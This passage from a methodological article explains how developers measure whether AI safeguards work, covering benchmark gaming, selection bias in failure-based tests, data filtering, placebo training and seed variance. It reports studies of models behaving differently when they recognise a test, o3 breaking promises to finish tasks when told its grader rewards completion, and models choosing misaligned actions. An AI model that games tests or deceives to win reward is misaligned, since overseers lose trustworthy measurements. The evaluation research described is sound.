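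The invented market in which one more point of score went with 1.6 fewer failures can show how this works. Suppose buyers start to choose models by that formula, and developers respond with test preparation that raises scores but prevents no failures. They prepare more when the formula gives the score more weight, and some are better at it than others, regardless of how capable their models are. Let b be the number of failures the formula subtracts per point, and let preparation add 0.5b² to the variance of the scores, which was 1.25. The covariance of score and failures is still −2, so the next fit gives

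b_new = 2/(1.25 + 0.5 × b_old²)

Starting from b = 1.6, successive refits give 0.79, 1.28, 0.97 and 1.16, and eventually settle near 1.09. The forecasts are then right on average again but less informative, because the scores now also reflect which developers prepared best. The correlation between score and failures has weakened from −0.80 to −0.66. If developers respond much more strongly, with a response strength of 3 instead of 0.5, the refits never settle. b ends up swinging between about 0.33 and 1.27, and each formula's forecasts are wrong once developers respond to it.

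### Fresh tests

Developers can replace a benchmark that no longer forecasts well with a new one, but held-out tests and realistic tests solve different problems. A held-out test, which the developer has never trained on or used to choose between versions, addresses leaked answers and optimisation for particular prompts. A realistic test, such as OpenAI's replay of old conversations, gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested and is closer to the format of real use. A held-out test can still look like a test to the model, and a developer can overfit to realistic conversations if it uses the same ones for every decision.

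Rewording old questions does not remove the effect of earlier exposure to them. In Singh's experiment, the average effect of exposure was 6.33 points on the exact tasks and 6.28 on paraphrases. It was still 4.05 points when Singh also renamed the data fields.

A developer can check whether an old benchmark still forecasts behaviour by running the old and fresh tests on both the previous and new versions of a model. Suppose the previous version fails on 4 percent of the old prompts and 6 percent of the fresh ones, while the new version fails on 2 percent and 6 percent. If the fresh test were just harder, both versions' failure rates should rise by about the same factor. Instead, the previous version's rate rose by half and the new version's tripled, so the apparent improvement was specific to the old test. To check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the developer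 can randomly add or remove signs of a test and see whether behaviour changes. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment suggests that these signs should include the test's purpose.

These checks compare tests with one another, so the forecast still needs checking against live use. The invented company could grade a random sample of one million turns after release to tell whether the true rate is 5 or 10 failures per 100,000 turns. It would expect about 50 failures, give or take 7, at the lower rate and about 100, give or take 10, at the higher one. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between its agent tests and live use. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its system card for GPT-6 Astra to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

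Keeping a test fresh is difficult when each new model learns from web data that includes papers about testing. Cam (2026) proposes in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that developers filter details of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods out of the training data. Cam acknowledges that the case so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Developers could test the proposal by training two models that differ only in whether the filter was used, then comparing how far each model's test results differ from its behaviour in realistic use.

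## Why does a lower failure rate in a new version not show that the safeguard worked?

Building two models that differ in only one safeguard is expensive, so developers usually compare a new version with the one it replaces and announce that the new version fails some percentage less often. That figure can describe the two products accurately, but it doesn't show that the safeguard caused the drop, because other things changed between the versions too. A badly chosen set of test prompts can also produce a drop even if nothing changed.

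OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the company's new default model made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated (invented) claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine and law. The same update also made the model smarter in general, better at deciding when to search the web, and more concise. Shorter answers alone can reduce the number of false claims. If the old model makes 20 claims per answer and 2 are false, and the new one makes 10 and 1 is false, the number of false claims falls by 50 percent, but a tenth of the claims are still false. OpenAI doesn't report how much shorter the answers became, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from concision. The company doesn't credit the drop to a particular safeguard, and the reported figure doesn't justify doing so.

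### What else changes between versions

A new version may start from a different base model or get more training of every kind, and greater capability alone can lower its failure rate, as it did in the invented market.

The system prompt often changes too, and its effect can be large. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each of 313 harmful requests 25 times. Adding a basic safety prompt cut the share of unsafe replies from 6.2 percent to 0.6 percent. A developer that added such a prompt in the same update as new safety training could see failures fall by nine tenths even if the training had no effect.

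Users and their requests also change. People who liked the old version's bad behavior may leave or switch to another model, and new features bring new kinds of requests. OpenAI researchers found that ChatGPT's failure rates typically changed more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next.

The measured failure rate also depends on the grader. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 replies from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 876 harmful prompts and had two language models grade them. One grader classified 16.9 percent of the replies as less than full refusals, and the other classified 20.7 percent that way. A developer that switched from the stricter grader to the more lenient one between versions would measure 18 percent fewer failures on identical replies.

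### OpenAI's update on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), covers psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. Its headline claim is that responses falling short of the desired behaviour became 65 to 80 percent less common. It gives three sets of figures:

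| Topic | Fall in failures, live traffic | Fall in failures, clinicians' ratings | Compliant replies, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The columns have different baselines. The live-traffic figures use the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, according to a footnote, and so do the automated tests. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older. The last column gives compliance instead of failures. Converted to failures, its three rows are falls of 89, 61 and 94 percent.

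The live-traffic figures are the best evidence of what users encountered. They support the claim that ChatGPT gave fewer bad replies after the update, but they are weaker evidence of why. OpenAI attributes the 65 percent drop in bad replies about self-harm to both "additional safeguards and the improved model". Around the same time, it expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and re-routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The re-routing may have changed which conversations the default model received.

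OpenAI doesn't say whether it compared the two versions over the same weeks. If the weeks differed, the 65 percent also reflects any change in users or in the detection system. Detection is a serious problem here because the conversations are so rare. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01 percent of messages, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find them. Suppose a fifth of the detected conversations are severe, and the model fails in 20 percent of the severe ones and 2 percent of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 5.6 percent. If a later version of the detector picks up many more mild conversations, so that only a twentieth are severe, the same model's failure rate falls by 48 percent, to 2.9 percent.

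The clinicians' ratings support a narrower claim, that the October model gave better replies than GPT-4o to hard conversations. They can't isolate the effect of the October update, because the baseline was GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. If the August version was already 39 percent better than GPT-4o on mental health, the update added nothing on this measure.

The clinicians' figures also probably measured something different from the automated ones. If both were based on the same conversations and the same standard, the August version of GPT-5 would have failed on mental health more than five times as often as GPT-4o, which seems unlikely.

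Disagreement among the clinicians may explain part of the gap. Pairs of clinicians reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time. If they make mistakes independently and are equally likely to misjudge failures and acceptable responses, 74 percent agreement means that each is wrong about 15 percent of the time. A true fall in failures from 40 to 10 percent would then be measured as a fall from 43 to 22 percent, a reduction of 48 percent instead of 75. So the clinicians' figures may understate the improvement over GPT-4o.

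The automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic. Both models faced the same conversations, so changes in traffic can't explain the difference. The scores are good evidence that the October model follows OpenAI's guidelines on these conversations far better than the August model did. But OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to grade it, so a high score mainly shows that the model learned what OpenAI taught it. The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effects of everything else in the update.

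### Categories that the update was not about

One rough check is to look at scores that the safeguard had no particular reason to change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has results for the August and October models in 13 categories of disallowed content, nine of which have nothing to do with distress. These are the failure rates, calculated from the published scores:

| Category | August | October | Change |
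|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
| Nine other categories | 6.7% to 34.7% | 4.1% to 29.4% | median −26% |

Failures fell in eight of the nine other categories. The largest fall was 58 percent, for exploitative sexual content, a larger fall than on either self-harm test. Perhaps the update included other safety training, or work on distress made the model more careful in general. A general gain in capability is a less likely explanation, because the hallucination rate on a test of factual questions rose from 49 to 52 percent.

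The falls for mental health and emotional reliance are far outside the range of the other nine, so something aimed at those two topics probably caused most of the improvement in them. The evidence for a targeted effect is weaker for self-harm. A reader who saw only the 47 percent would not know that unrelated categories had improved by about half as much.

### A test made of old failures

All these tests also favour a new model because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes the tests hardest for the models whose failures went into them. OpenAI had a good reason to choose such cases, since a test that every model passes can't measure progress, and it says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

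Whether a model fails on a prompt is partly a matter of chance. Larsen tested four small open models at several randomness settings and found that, depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of harmful prompts received more than one verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) over 20 attempts. A set of failures collected from a single attempt will therefore include some prompts that the model usually handles well, and many of those failures will disappear on a second attempt. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to look less extreme when measured again.

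Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts. Its model fails half the time on 1,000 of them and 5 percent of the time on the other 9,000. One pass produces about 500 + 450 = 950 failures, an overall rate of 9.5 percent, and the developer turns those 950 prompts into a safety test. The model has failed every one of them. If the developer now runs the same model on them again, the expected failure rate is

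(500 × 0.5 + 450 × 0.05)/950 = 28.7%

Failures have apparently fallen by 71 percent, and nobody has touched the model.

Now the developer tries a different model. It also fails on 9.5 percent of the full set, but its weak spots are unrelated to the old model's. The 950 prompts are therefore no harder for it than any others, and it fails 9.5 percent of them. This makes it look three times as safe as the old model did on its second pass, although the two models are equally safe.

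The general formula shows what the test rewards. Let p be the old model's chance of failing on a given prompt and q the new model's. On prompts selected because the old model failed them once, the new model's expected failure rate is

E[pq]/E[p] = E[q] + Cov(p, q)/E[p]

E[q] is the new model's failure rate on the full set, which is what the developer wants to know. The second term is a penalty for sharing the old model's weak spots. For the old model itself, the overlap is complete and the penalty is Var(p)/E[p], or 19.2 points here.

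| Model | All 10,000 prompts | The 950 selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, first pass | 9.5% | 100% |
| Old model, second pass | 9.5% | 28.7% |
| Model with unrelated weak spots | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Old model with every chance of failure halved | 4.75% | 14.3% |

The model in the last row is the safest, since its safeguard halves failures everywhere. Yet the test ranks it below a model that is no safer than the old one.

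Selection also misleads in the other direction. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and no safety prompt, 277 of the 313 requests got five safe replies out of five. When each of those 277 was tried 20 more times, 21 got at least one unsafe reply. The overall rate of unsafe replies hardly changed, from 5.9 percent after five attempts to 6.2 percent after 25. A developer that had dropped the 36 requests that failed early would have seen the failure rate rise from zero.

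OpenAI's figures probably avoid the crude version of this problem, in which a developer counts the old model's original failures as its score. That method would have given the August model a score of zero, but OpenAI ran the finished tests on it retrospectively, and it passed 27 percent of the mental-health cases. A model that still fails 73 percent of the time has persistent weaknesses on those prompts, not just bad luck.

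Selecting test conversations for past failures still puts the old model at a disadvantage because of its own weak spots, and the published results don't show how large that disadvantage is. Failure rates also fell in live traffic, where OpenAI didn't report selecting conversations this way, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. The falls were smaller in live traffic than on the tests for mental health (65 percent against 89) and emotional reliance (80 percent against 94), as would happen if selection had exaggerated the test results. But for self-harm the fall was slightly larger in live traffic, and the two kinds of measurement differ in other ways.

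### An older version of the problem

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied tests made harder by removing questions that are easy for an "adversary" model. They used 18 language models as adversaries on four datasets of questions about language and common sense. On one dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, but none scored above 45 percent after filtering with a strong adversary.

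The filtering hurt the adversary most. A model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the test had been filtered by a model with the same pretrained base. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary. The filtered tests contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed about the answer. Safety tests could have the same fault, because a search for failures will also collect good replies that a grader wrongly flagged.

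These tests measured the accuracy of models that are tiny by current standards, but the formula doesn't depend on model size or the kind of failure. Phang and colleagues advised researchers to evaluate many models and not to use the adversary to measure how hard a test is. Reporting "X percent fewer failures than the last version" on a test built from the last version's failures goes against this advice.

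### Fresh draws and neutral prompts

The easiest remedy is to discard the replies used to choose the prompts and run the old model again alongside the new one. In the example, this lowers the old model's measured failure rate from 100 to 28.7 percent. The model whose every chance of failure was halved is then correctly measured at half the old rate. But the model with unrelated weak spots still appears to fail 67 percent less often than the old one.

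To fix that, the developer has to choose prompts without reference to either model's performance, for instance by taking a random sample of conversations about self-harm. In the example, the old model and the one with unrelated weak spots would then both fail 9.5 percent of the time, as they should.

When failures are rare, both models reply well to nearly all neutral prompts, so testing on them is wasteful. A developer can keep its hard prompts if it also keeps some of the prompts that the old model passed. Here it would run both versions on the 950 failures and a random 950 of the 9,050 passes, counting each result from the second group about 9.5 times to make up for the omitted passes. On a fresh run, the old model fails 28.7 percent of the first group and 7.5 percent of the second. With this weighting, its overall failure rate is again 9.5 percent.

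If the developer has already discarded the prompts that the old model passed, it can at least reverse the selection by collecting prompts that the new model failed in one run, then testing both models on them again. When the models differ only in where their weak spots are, the old one now fails 9.5 percent of the time and the new one 28.7 percent, so the apparent improvement reverses. A safeguard that halves the chance of failure on every prompt still shows an improvement, because the new model fails half as often as the old one even on prompts picked from its own failures.

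OpenAI's second reported result was that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Selection could affect this result too, since users presumably flagged answers from earlier models. Interpreting the figure requires knowing whether GPT-5.3 Instant generated new answers to those prompts and whether its own earlier answers were among those flagged.

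### The same model with two scores

A before-and-after comparison also needs both scores to come from the same edition of the test. Sixteen days after announcing the results of the update on sensitive conversations, OpenAI published another system card, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). It lists the August model's score on emotional reliance as 0.688, up from 0.507. By these scores, the model's failures fell by 37 percent months after its release. On a jailbreak test with the same name, its pass rate fell from between 93 and 97 percent, depending on the type of request, to 68 percent.

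OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and it said in its GPT-5.2 card that values for older models may differ slightly from those published at launch. The eighteen-point difference is more than slight. Comparing scores across the two documents is therefore misleading, but the comparison between the August and October models is stable within each one. Emotional-reliance failures fell by 95 percent in the first document and 96 percent in the second.

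GPT-5.1 Instant also shows that failure rates on a hard test and in live use can move in opposite directions. Its failure rate on the mental-health test was 11.7 percent, about double the October model's 5.6 percent. But early measurements in live use showed a slight improvement, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in it. The test consists of very long conversations in which earlier turns contain bad replies from past models, and few users have conversations like that.

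The next version, GPT-5.2 Instant, reversed the result on the test. According to OpenAI's scores, mental-health failures fell from 11.7 to 0.5 percent, while failures on hateful content nearly doubled, from 10.3 to 19.8 percent. OpenAI published both figures, but quoting only one could have made the model look much safer or much less safe than its predecessor.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its two baselines

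A safeguard can appear helpful or harmful on the same test, depending on the choice of baseline. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's offensive capabilities.

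Whether a model's hacking skills were reduced depends on which model it is compared with. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives three results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, less than the 90.5 percent solved by a version trained without the data cuts but more than the 33.3 percent solved by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

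Someone who compared only the old and new releases would conclude that removing the hacking material had more than doubled the model's hacking ability. The version without the cuts shows what went wrong:

81.0 − 33.3 = (90.5 − 33.3) + (81.0 − 90.5)

47.7 = 57.2 − 9.5

The first term on the right is the effect of everything that changed between K3 and K3.1 Pro except the data cuts. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The second term is the effect of the data cuts, which is negative, as Moonshot intended. The other training raised the score six times as much as the cuts lowered it.

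Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this a rare with-and-without comparison and suggests that other developers publish similar ones. He also points out that the effect is modest, and that 81 percent is a high score on a test where the model has to take control of software such as the Linux kernel. The 9.5-point difference comes from one pair of models on a private test, so part of it could be chance variation between training runs. This comparison is still much better evidence about the data cuts than the comparison with K3.

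The comparison with K3 instead shows that, on this test, Moonshot's newest open model is clearly more dangerous than its last one, which matters to anyone who defends computer systems. A defender may also want to know whether the release gave attackers something they couldn't already download. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, so K3.1 Pro did not exceed what was already available, though the version without the data cuts would have.

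## Which experiments show that a safeguard changed the model's behaviour?

A doctor who gives a patient a drug can't also see how that patient would have fared without it, so medical trials compare groups of different people. AI developers can get closer to seeing both outcomes by giving two copies of a model the same prompt and applying the safeguard to only one. Testing one copy doesn't affect the other, and developers can repeat the comparison as often as their budget allows.

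Developers can test a filter or a system prompt by switching it off, which takes seconds, but to test one ingredient of training they have to train a second model without it.

### Switching a safeguard on and off

A filter that blocks bad replies is the easiest safeguard to test, because the model writes its reply before the filter acts. The developer can see what the user would get with the filter and without it. Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies to test prompts and 200 of them are bad. If the filter blocks 150 of the bad replies and 90 good ones, failures fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent at the cost of 90 useful answers. Nobody has to estimate the counterfactual for these replies. (A longer conversation is harder, since a user who meets a blocked reply may rephrase the question.)

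A system prompt changes the reply itself, so the developer has to run the model twice. Replies are partly random, which means that one pair of them shows little. Let pᵢ(1) and pᵢ(0) be the chances of failure on prompt i with and without the safeguard. The effect over n prompts is

(1/n) · Σ [pᵢ(1) − pᵢ(0)]

and the developer estimates each chance by sampling several replies. Every prompt serves as its own control, so the hard ones can't all end up on one side. The experiment in which a basic safety prompt cut Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe replies from 6.2 to 0.6 percent had this form. It is strong evidence that the prompt caused the fall, because the model and the 313 requests stayed the same.

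OpenAI could test a newer ChatGPT safeguard, "safety summaries", this way. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a separate model writes short notes that ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, on difficult tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses rose by 52 percent for harm to others and by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm.

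A proper on-off test would give one model the same conversations with and without the summaries. OpenAI describes its check of everyday answer quality as this kind of test, and found no meaningful user preference either way. But it credits the safety gains to a set of updates that also included new training, and it doesn't say that the same model ran in both conditions. The gains may therefore combine the effects of the summaries and the training.

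OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates either. A 52 percent rise could take safe responses from 20 to 30.4 percent, which would remove 13 percent of the failures, or from 60 to 91.2 percent, which would remove 78 percent of them.

Sawarni and colleagues ran a cleaner on-off test alongside their randomised one. The agent, GPT-5 nano, handled orders in τ-bench Retail under nine different review rules. Under each rule, a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed every proposed tool call of one kind, such as looking up order details, and let all others through. The researchers ran 456 episodes per rule, and the estimated success rate was higher under all nine rules than in episodes without any review. With two groups of 456 and a success rate near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so a test of this size can easily miss a gain of a few points.

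### Training a matched model

If a developer removes documents about dangerous biology from the training data, that safeguard can't be switched off in the trained model. To find out whether it changed the model's behaviour, the developer has to train another model on the full data and keep everything else the same.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained one model of 6.9 billion parameters on unfiltered text. They trained another of the same size and architecture after removing every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, drawn from papers on biology with both peaceful and hostile uses. The filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. Both models were trained on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). For the filtered model,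 the researchers repeated some of the remaining text to reach that total.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original version, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them. Guessing scores about 25 percent on both the filtered and the harder version.

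| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

On the harder version, the filtered model did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and the filter removed 7.6 of those points, or 42 percent. General ability hardly changed. Three other combinations of stricter and looser filters gave similar results, and every filtered model scored at least 6 points below the unfiltered one on the multiple-choice version.

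The experiment measures the effect of replacing the biology documents with other text, which is the comparison a developer with a fixed training budget needs. It does not measure the effect of removing the documents and training for less time.

EleutherAI, which led the *Deep Ignorance* research, said in its announcement that no company reporting that it filtered data for safety had published a precise measure of the causal effect. Companies have since published some evidence. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent, measured relative to chance. Moonshot's version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data cuts allows a similar comparison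 on a much stronger model.

A series of matched pairs at different model sizes is more convincing than a single pair, because a lucky training run could produce one large gap but is unlikely to produce a steady trend. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained filtered and unfiltered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead of individual tokens, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

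*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in models of protein sequences with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the pretraining data lowered performance on them, more so in larger models, and left performance on other proteins intact. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an evaluation of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, that found one implementation of filtering ineffective. It adds that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

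Researchers can also use matched models to test what happens when a developer adds something. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave worse because they read so much about misbehaving AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI they read, then tested them on thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The researchers wrote documents describing situations like those in one set of scenarios, but wrote none for the other set. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training data.

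| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 percent matters most, because memorising documents about those scenarios can't explain it. All four models then went through identical safety training. Under a system prompt with an instruction to behave well, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

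### Placebo training

Extra training can change a model's behaviour whatever its content, so a developer who compares a model before and after safety training measures the combined effect of the safety content and the extra training. To separate the two, the developer can give another copy of the original model placebo training, which has the same format and number of steps but uses content that should have no bearing on safety.

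In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning small models on harmless questions and answers made them more willing to fulfil harmful requests. To separate the effect of the training process from that of the content, they had Llama-3.2-1B answer the same questions and then trained it on its own answers. Its harmfulness rose far less, so most of the damage came from the new content, even though none of it was harmful. Safety training written in an unfamiliar style could do some of the same damage, in which case comparing the trained model with the untrained one would understate the benefit of the safety content.

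Comparing a trained model with an untrained control can even make an effect appear to go in the wrong direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 acted on its beliefs about its grader, the program that scores a model's work during training. They trained two copies on matched sets of invented documents, one claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise.

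For a version from late in o3's training, the copy told that its grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87 percent of the time, and the other copy did so 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, both well below the rate before training on any documents. The claim about task completion raised the early version's promise-breaking by 16 points compared with the other copy, but someone who had trained only the first copy would have concluded that the claim made the model more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents lowered the rate in both copies by making honesty more prominent in general.

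Random rewards can serve as a placebo in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) made this comparison while training a model to reason in Greek. Real rewards cut the share of answers that ignored the requested format from 24 to 2.5 percent, while random rewards made no visible difference.

A placebo can also apply the same training to a different part of the model. *SafeEvo* (2026) compares safety training confined to a "circuit", a part of the network that its method selects as important for safety, with the same training confined to a randomly chosen part of equal width. In Llama, harmful requests succeeded 8.81 percent of the time against the least safe of four circuit-trained models and 11.32 percent of the time against the safest of 18 controls. If the choice of part made no difference,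 the chance that the four circuit-trained models would be the safest of the 22 is 1 in 7,315. The result supports the choice of circuit, but it doesn't show whether safety training works, because the controls had safety training too.

### Several ingredients at once

Most products combine safeguards, and the effect of one can depend on which others are present. A factorial design trains or runs every combination. These are invented failure rates per 100,000 turns:

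| | No safety training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| No data filter | 10 | 5 |
| Data filter | 6 | 4 |

On its own, the training prevents 5 failures and the filter prevents 4. Together they prevent 6, because they catch many of the same failures. The interaction measures the overlap:

4 − 6 − 5 + 10 = 3

Developers often run an ablation instead, removing one ingredient at a time from the finished system. Here an ablation would show that the training prevents 2 failures and the filter prevents 1. Adding each ingredient separately to a bare model would show that the training prevents 5 and the filter prevents 4. All four numbers are correct treatment effects, but they measure the effects of different changes. A developer deciding whether to drop the filter from the finished product needs the filter's ablation result, 1 failure prevented.

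Factorial designs also save training runs. With 20 runs, five in each cell, researchers can estimate the average effect of each ingredient by comparing ten runs with the other ten. Two separate experiments of ten runs each could only compare five with five. The interaction is harder to measure, with a standard error twice that of an average effect. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 32 with five ingredients.

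O'Brien and colleagues tested their data filter and circuit breaking, separately and together. Circuit breaking is a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It prevented the model from using dangerous information in the prompt, which the filter could not do. But further training on ordinary text quickly removed circuit breaking's effect, while the filter's effect lasted. The combination resisted several kinds of attack better than either safeguard alone. No model withstood an attack that combined further training on dangerous material with dangerous information in the prompt.

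Tice and colleagues also trained a model on filtered text plus documents about well-behaved AI, and it performed about as well as the model trained with the documents but without filtering. In the first set of scenarios, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points without the documents but made almost no difference once they were included. Adding the separate effects of filtering and the documents would have predicted a rate of misaligned choices below zero.

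### Why more prompts don't replace more training runs

Training a model involves chance. A random seed sets the order of the data and often the model's starting values, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model. A test with 10,000 prompts measures one finished model precisely, but it can't show how another model trained with the same recipe would turn out.

The score of one training run is the recipe's average, plus the luck of the run, plus the luck of the prompts and replies. Let v_run be the variance between runs and v_prompt the variance of a single graded reply. With n prompts, one run's score has variance v_run + v_prompt/n. Averaging R independent runs, each with its own prompts, divides this by R, and subtracting one arm of the experiment from the other doubles it:

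Var(difference) = 2(v_run/R + v_prompt/(Rn))

Suppose a safeguard seems to lower failures by 5 points in a test with a failure rate of about 20 percent, 10,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. Then v_run is 9 and v_prompt is 20 × 80 = 1,600, both in squared percentage points. The prompts add only 1,600 / 10,000 = 0.16 to the variance.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Size of the 5-point fall |
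|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs ignored | 0.57 points | 8.8 standard errors |
| One run per arm | 4.28 points | 1.2 standard errors |
| Five runs per arm | 1.91 points | 2.6 standard errors |

Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as more than chance. With one run per arm, the fall would be only 1.2 standard errors even with a million prompts. The figure of 8.8 shows that these two finished models really differ, which is enough for a buyer choosing between them, but it doesn't show that the safeguard caused the difference.

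On-off tests mostly avoid this problem because they compare the same trained model with and without the safeguard, so any chance effects of training are present in both conditions. However, the result applies only to that model.

A standard deviation of 3 points is realistic for small models. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of the harmful requests after the same training on the same data. A range of nine points across five runs usually means a standard deviation of about four, and some of that comes from randomness in the replies.

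Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times and got accuracy scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. They had already built five new training datasets to fix differences smaller than the gap between these scores. Using a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that they would need about 11 runs per arm for a 90 percent chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points. The same formula gives eight runs per arm for the 5-point fall in the table. But three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and one low score caused nearly all of the spread here.

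The largest measurement of run-to-run variation in safety comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each model the same safety training with two seeds. This produced 150 models, each with a billion parameters. Each model gave 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Even with more than 64,000 replies per model, a single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its dataset's average. Using three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points, as dividing by √3 predicts. Comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time, judged against the average of all six models per dataset.

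The dataset accounted for 49 percent of the variance in failure rates, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent, all with wide intervals. A developer could repeat only the safety training, which is much cheaper than repeating pretraining as well, but ten repeats on one pretrained model would lower the error only from 3.4 to about 2.8 points, because all ten would share the random variation from that pretraining run.

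If the safeguard is a kind of safety training, the developer can start both arms from the same pretrained model. Chance differences from pretraining then largely cancel, and the standard error of a comparison with one run per arm falls from about 4.9 points to 3.0. Tice and colleagues did something similar in a follow-up, where they added their documents only in the last tenth of training, to models that shared a pretraining run with the unfiltered one. A result obtained this way may not hold for other pretrained models.

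Published studies often repeat training too few times. *HARC* (2026) reports three training seeds for its own safety method and one for each rival method. With a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, the standard error of a comparison is then 3.5 points, compared with 4.2 for one seed each and 2.4 for three seeds each. *SHARD* (2026) lacked the resources to retrain every model, so it drew five sets of replies from the existing models, and it acknowledges that this doesn't substitute for retraining.

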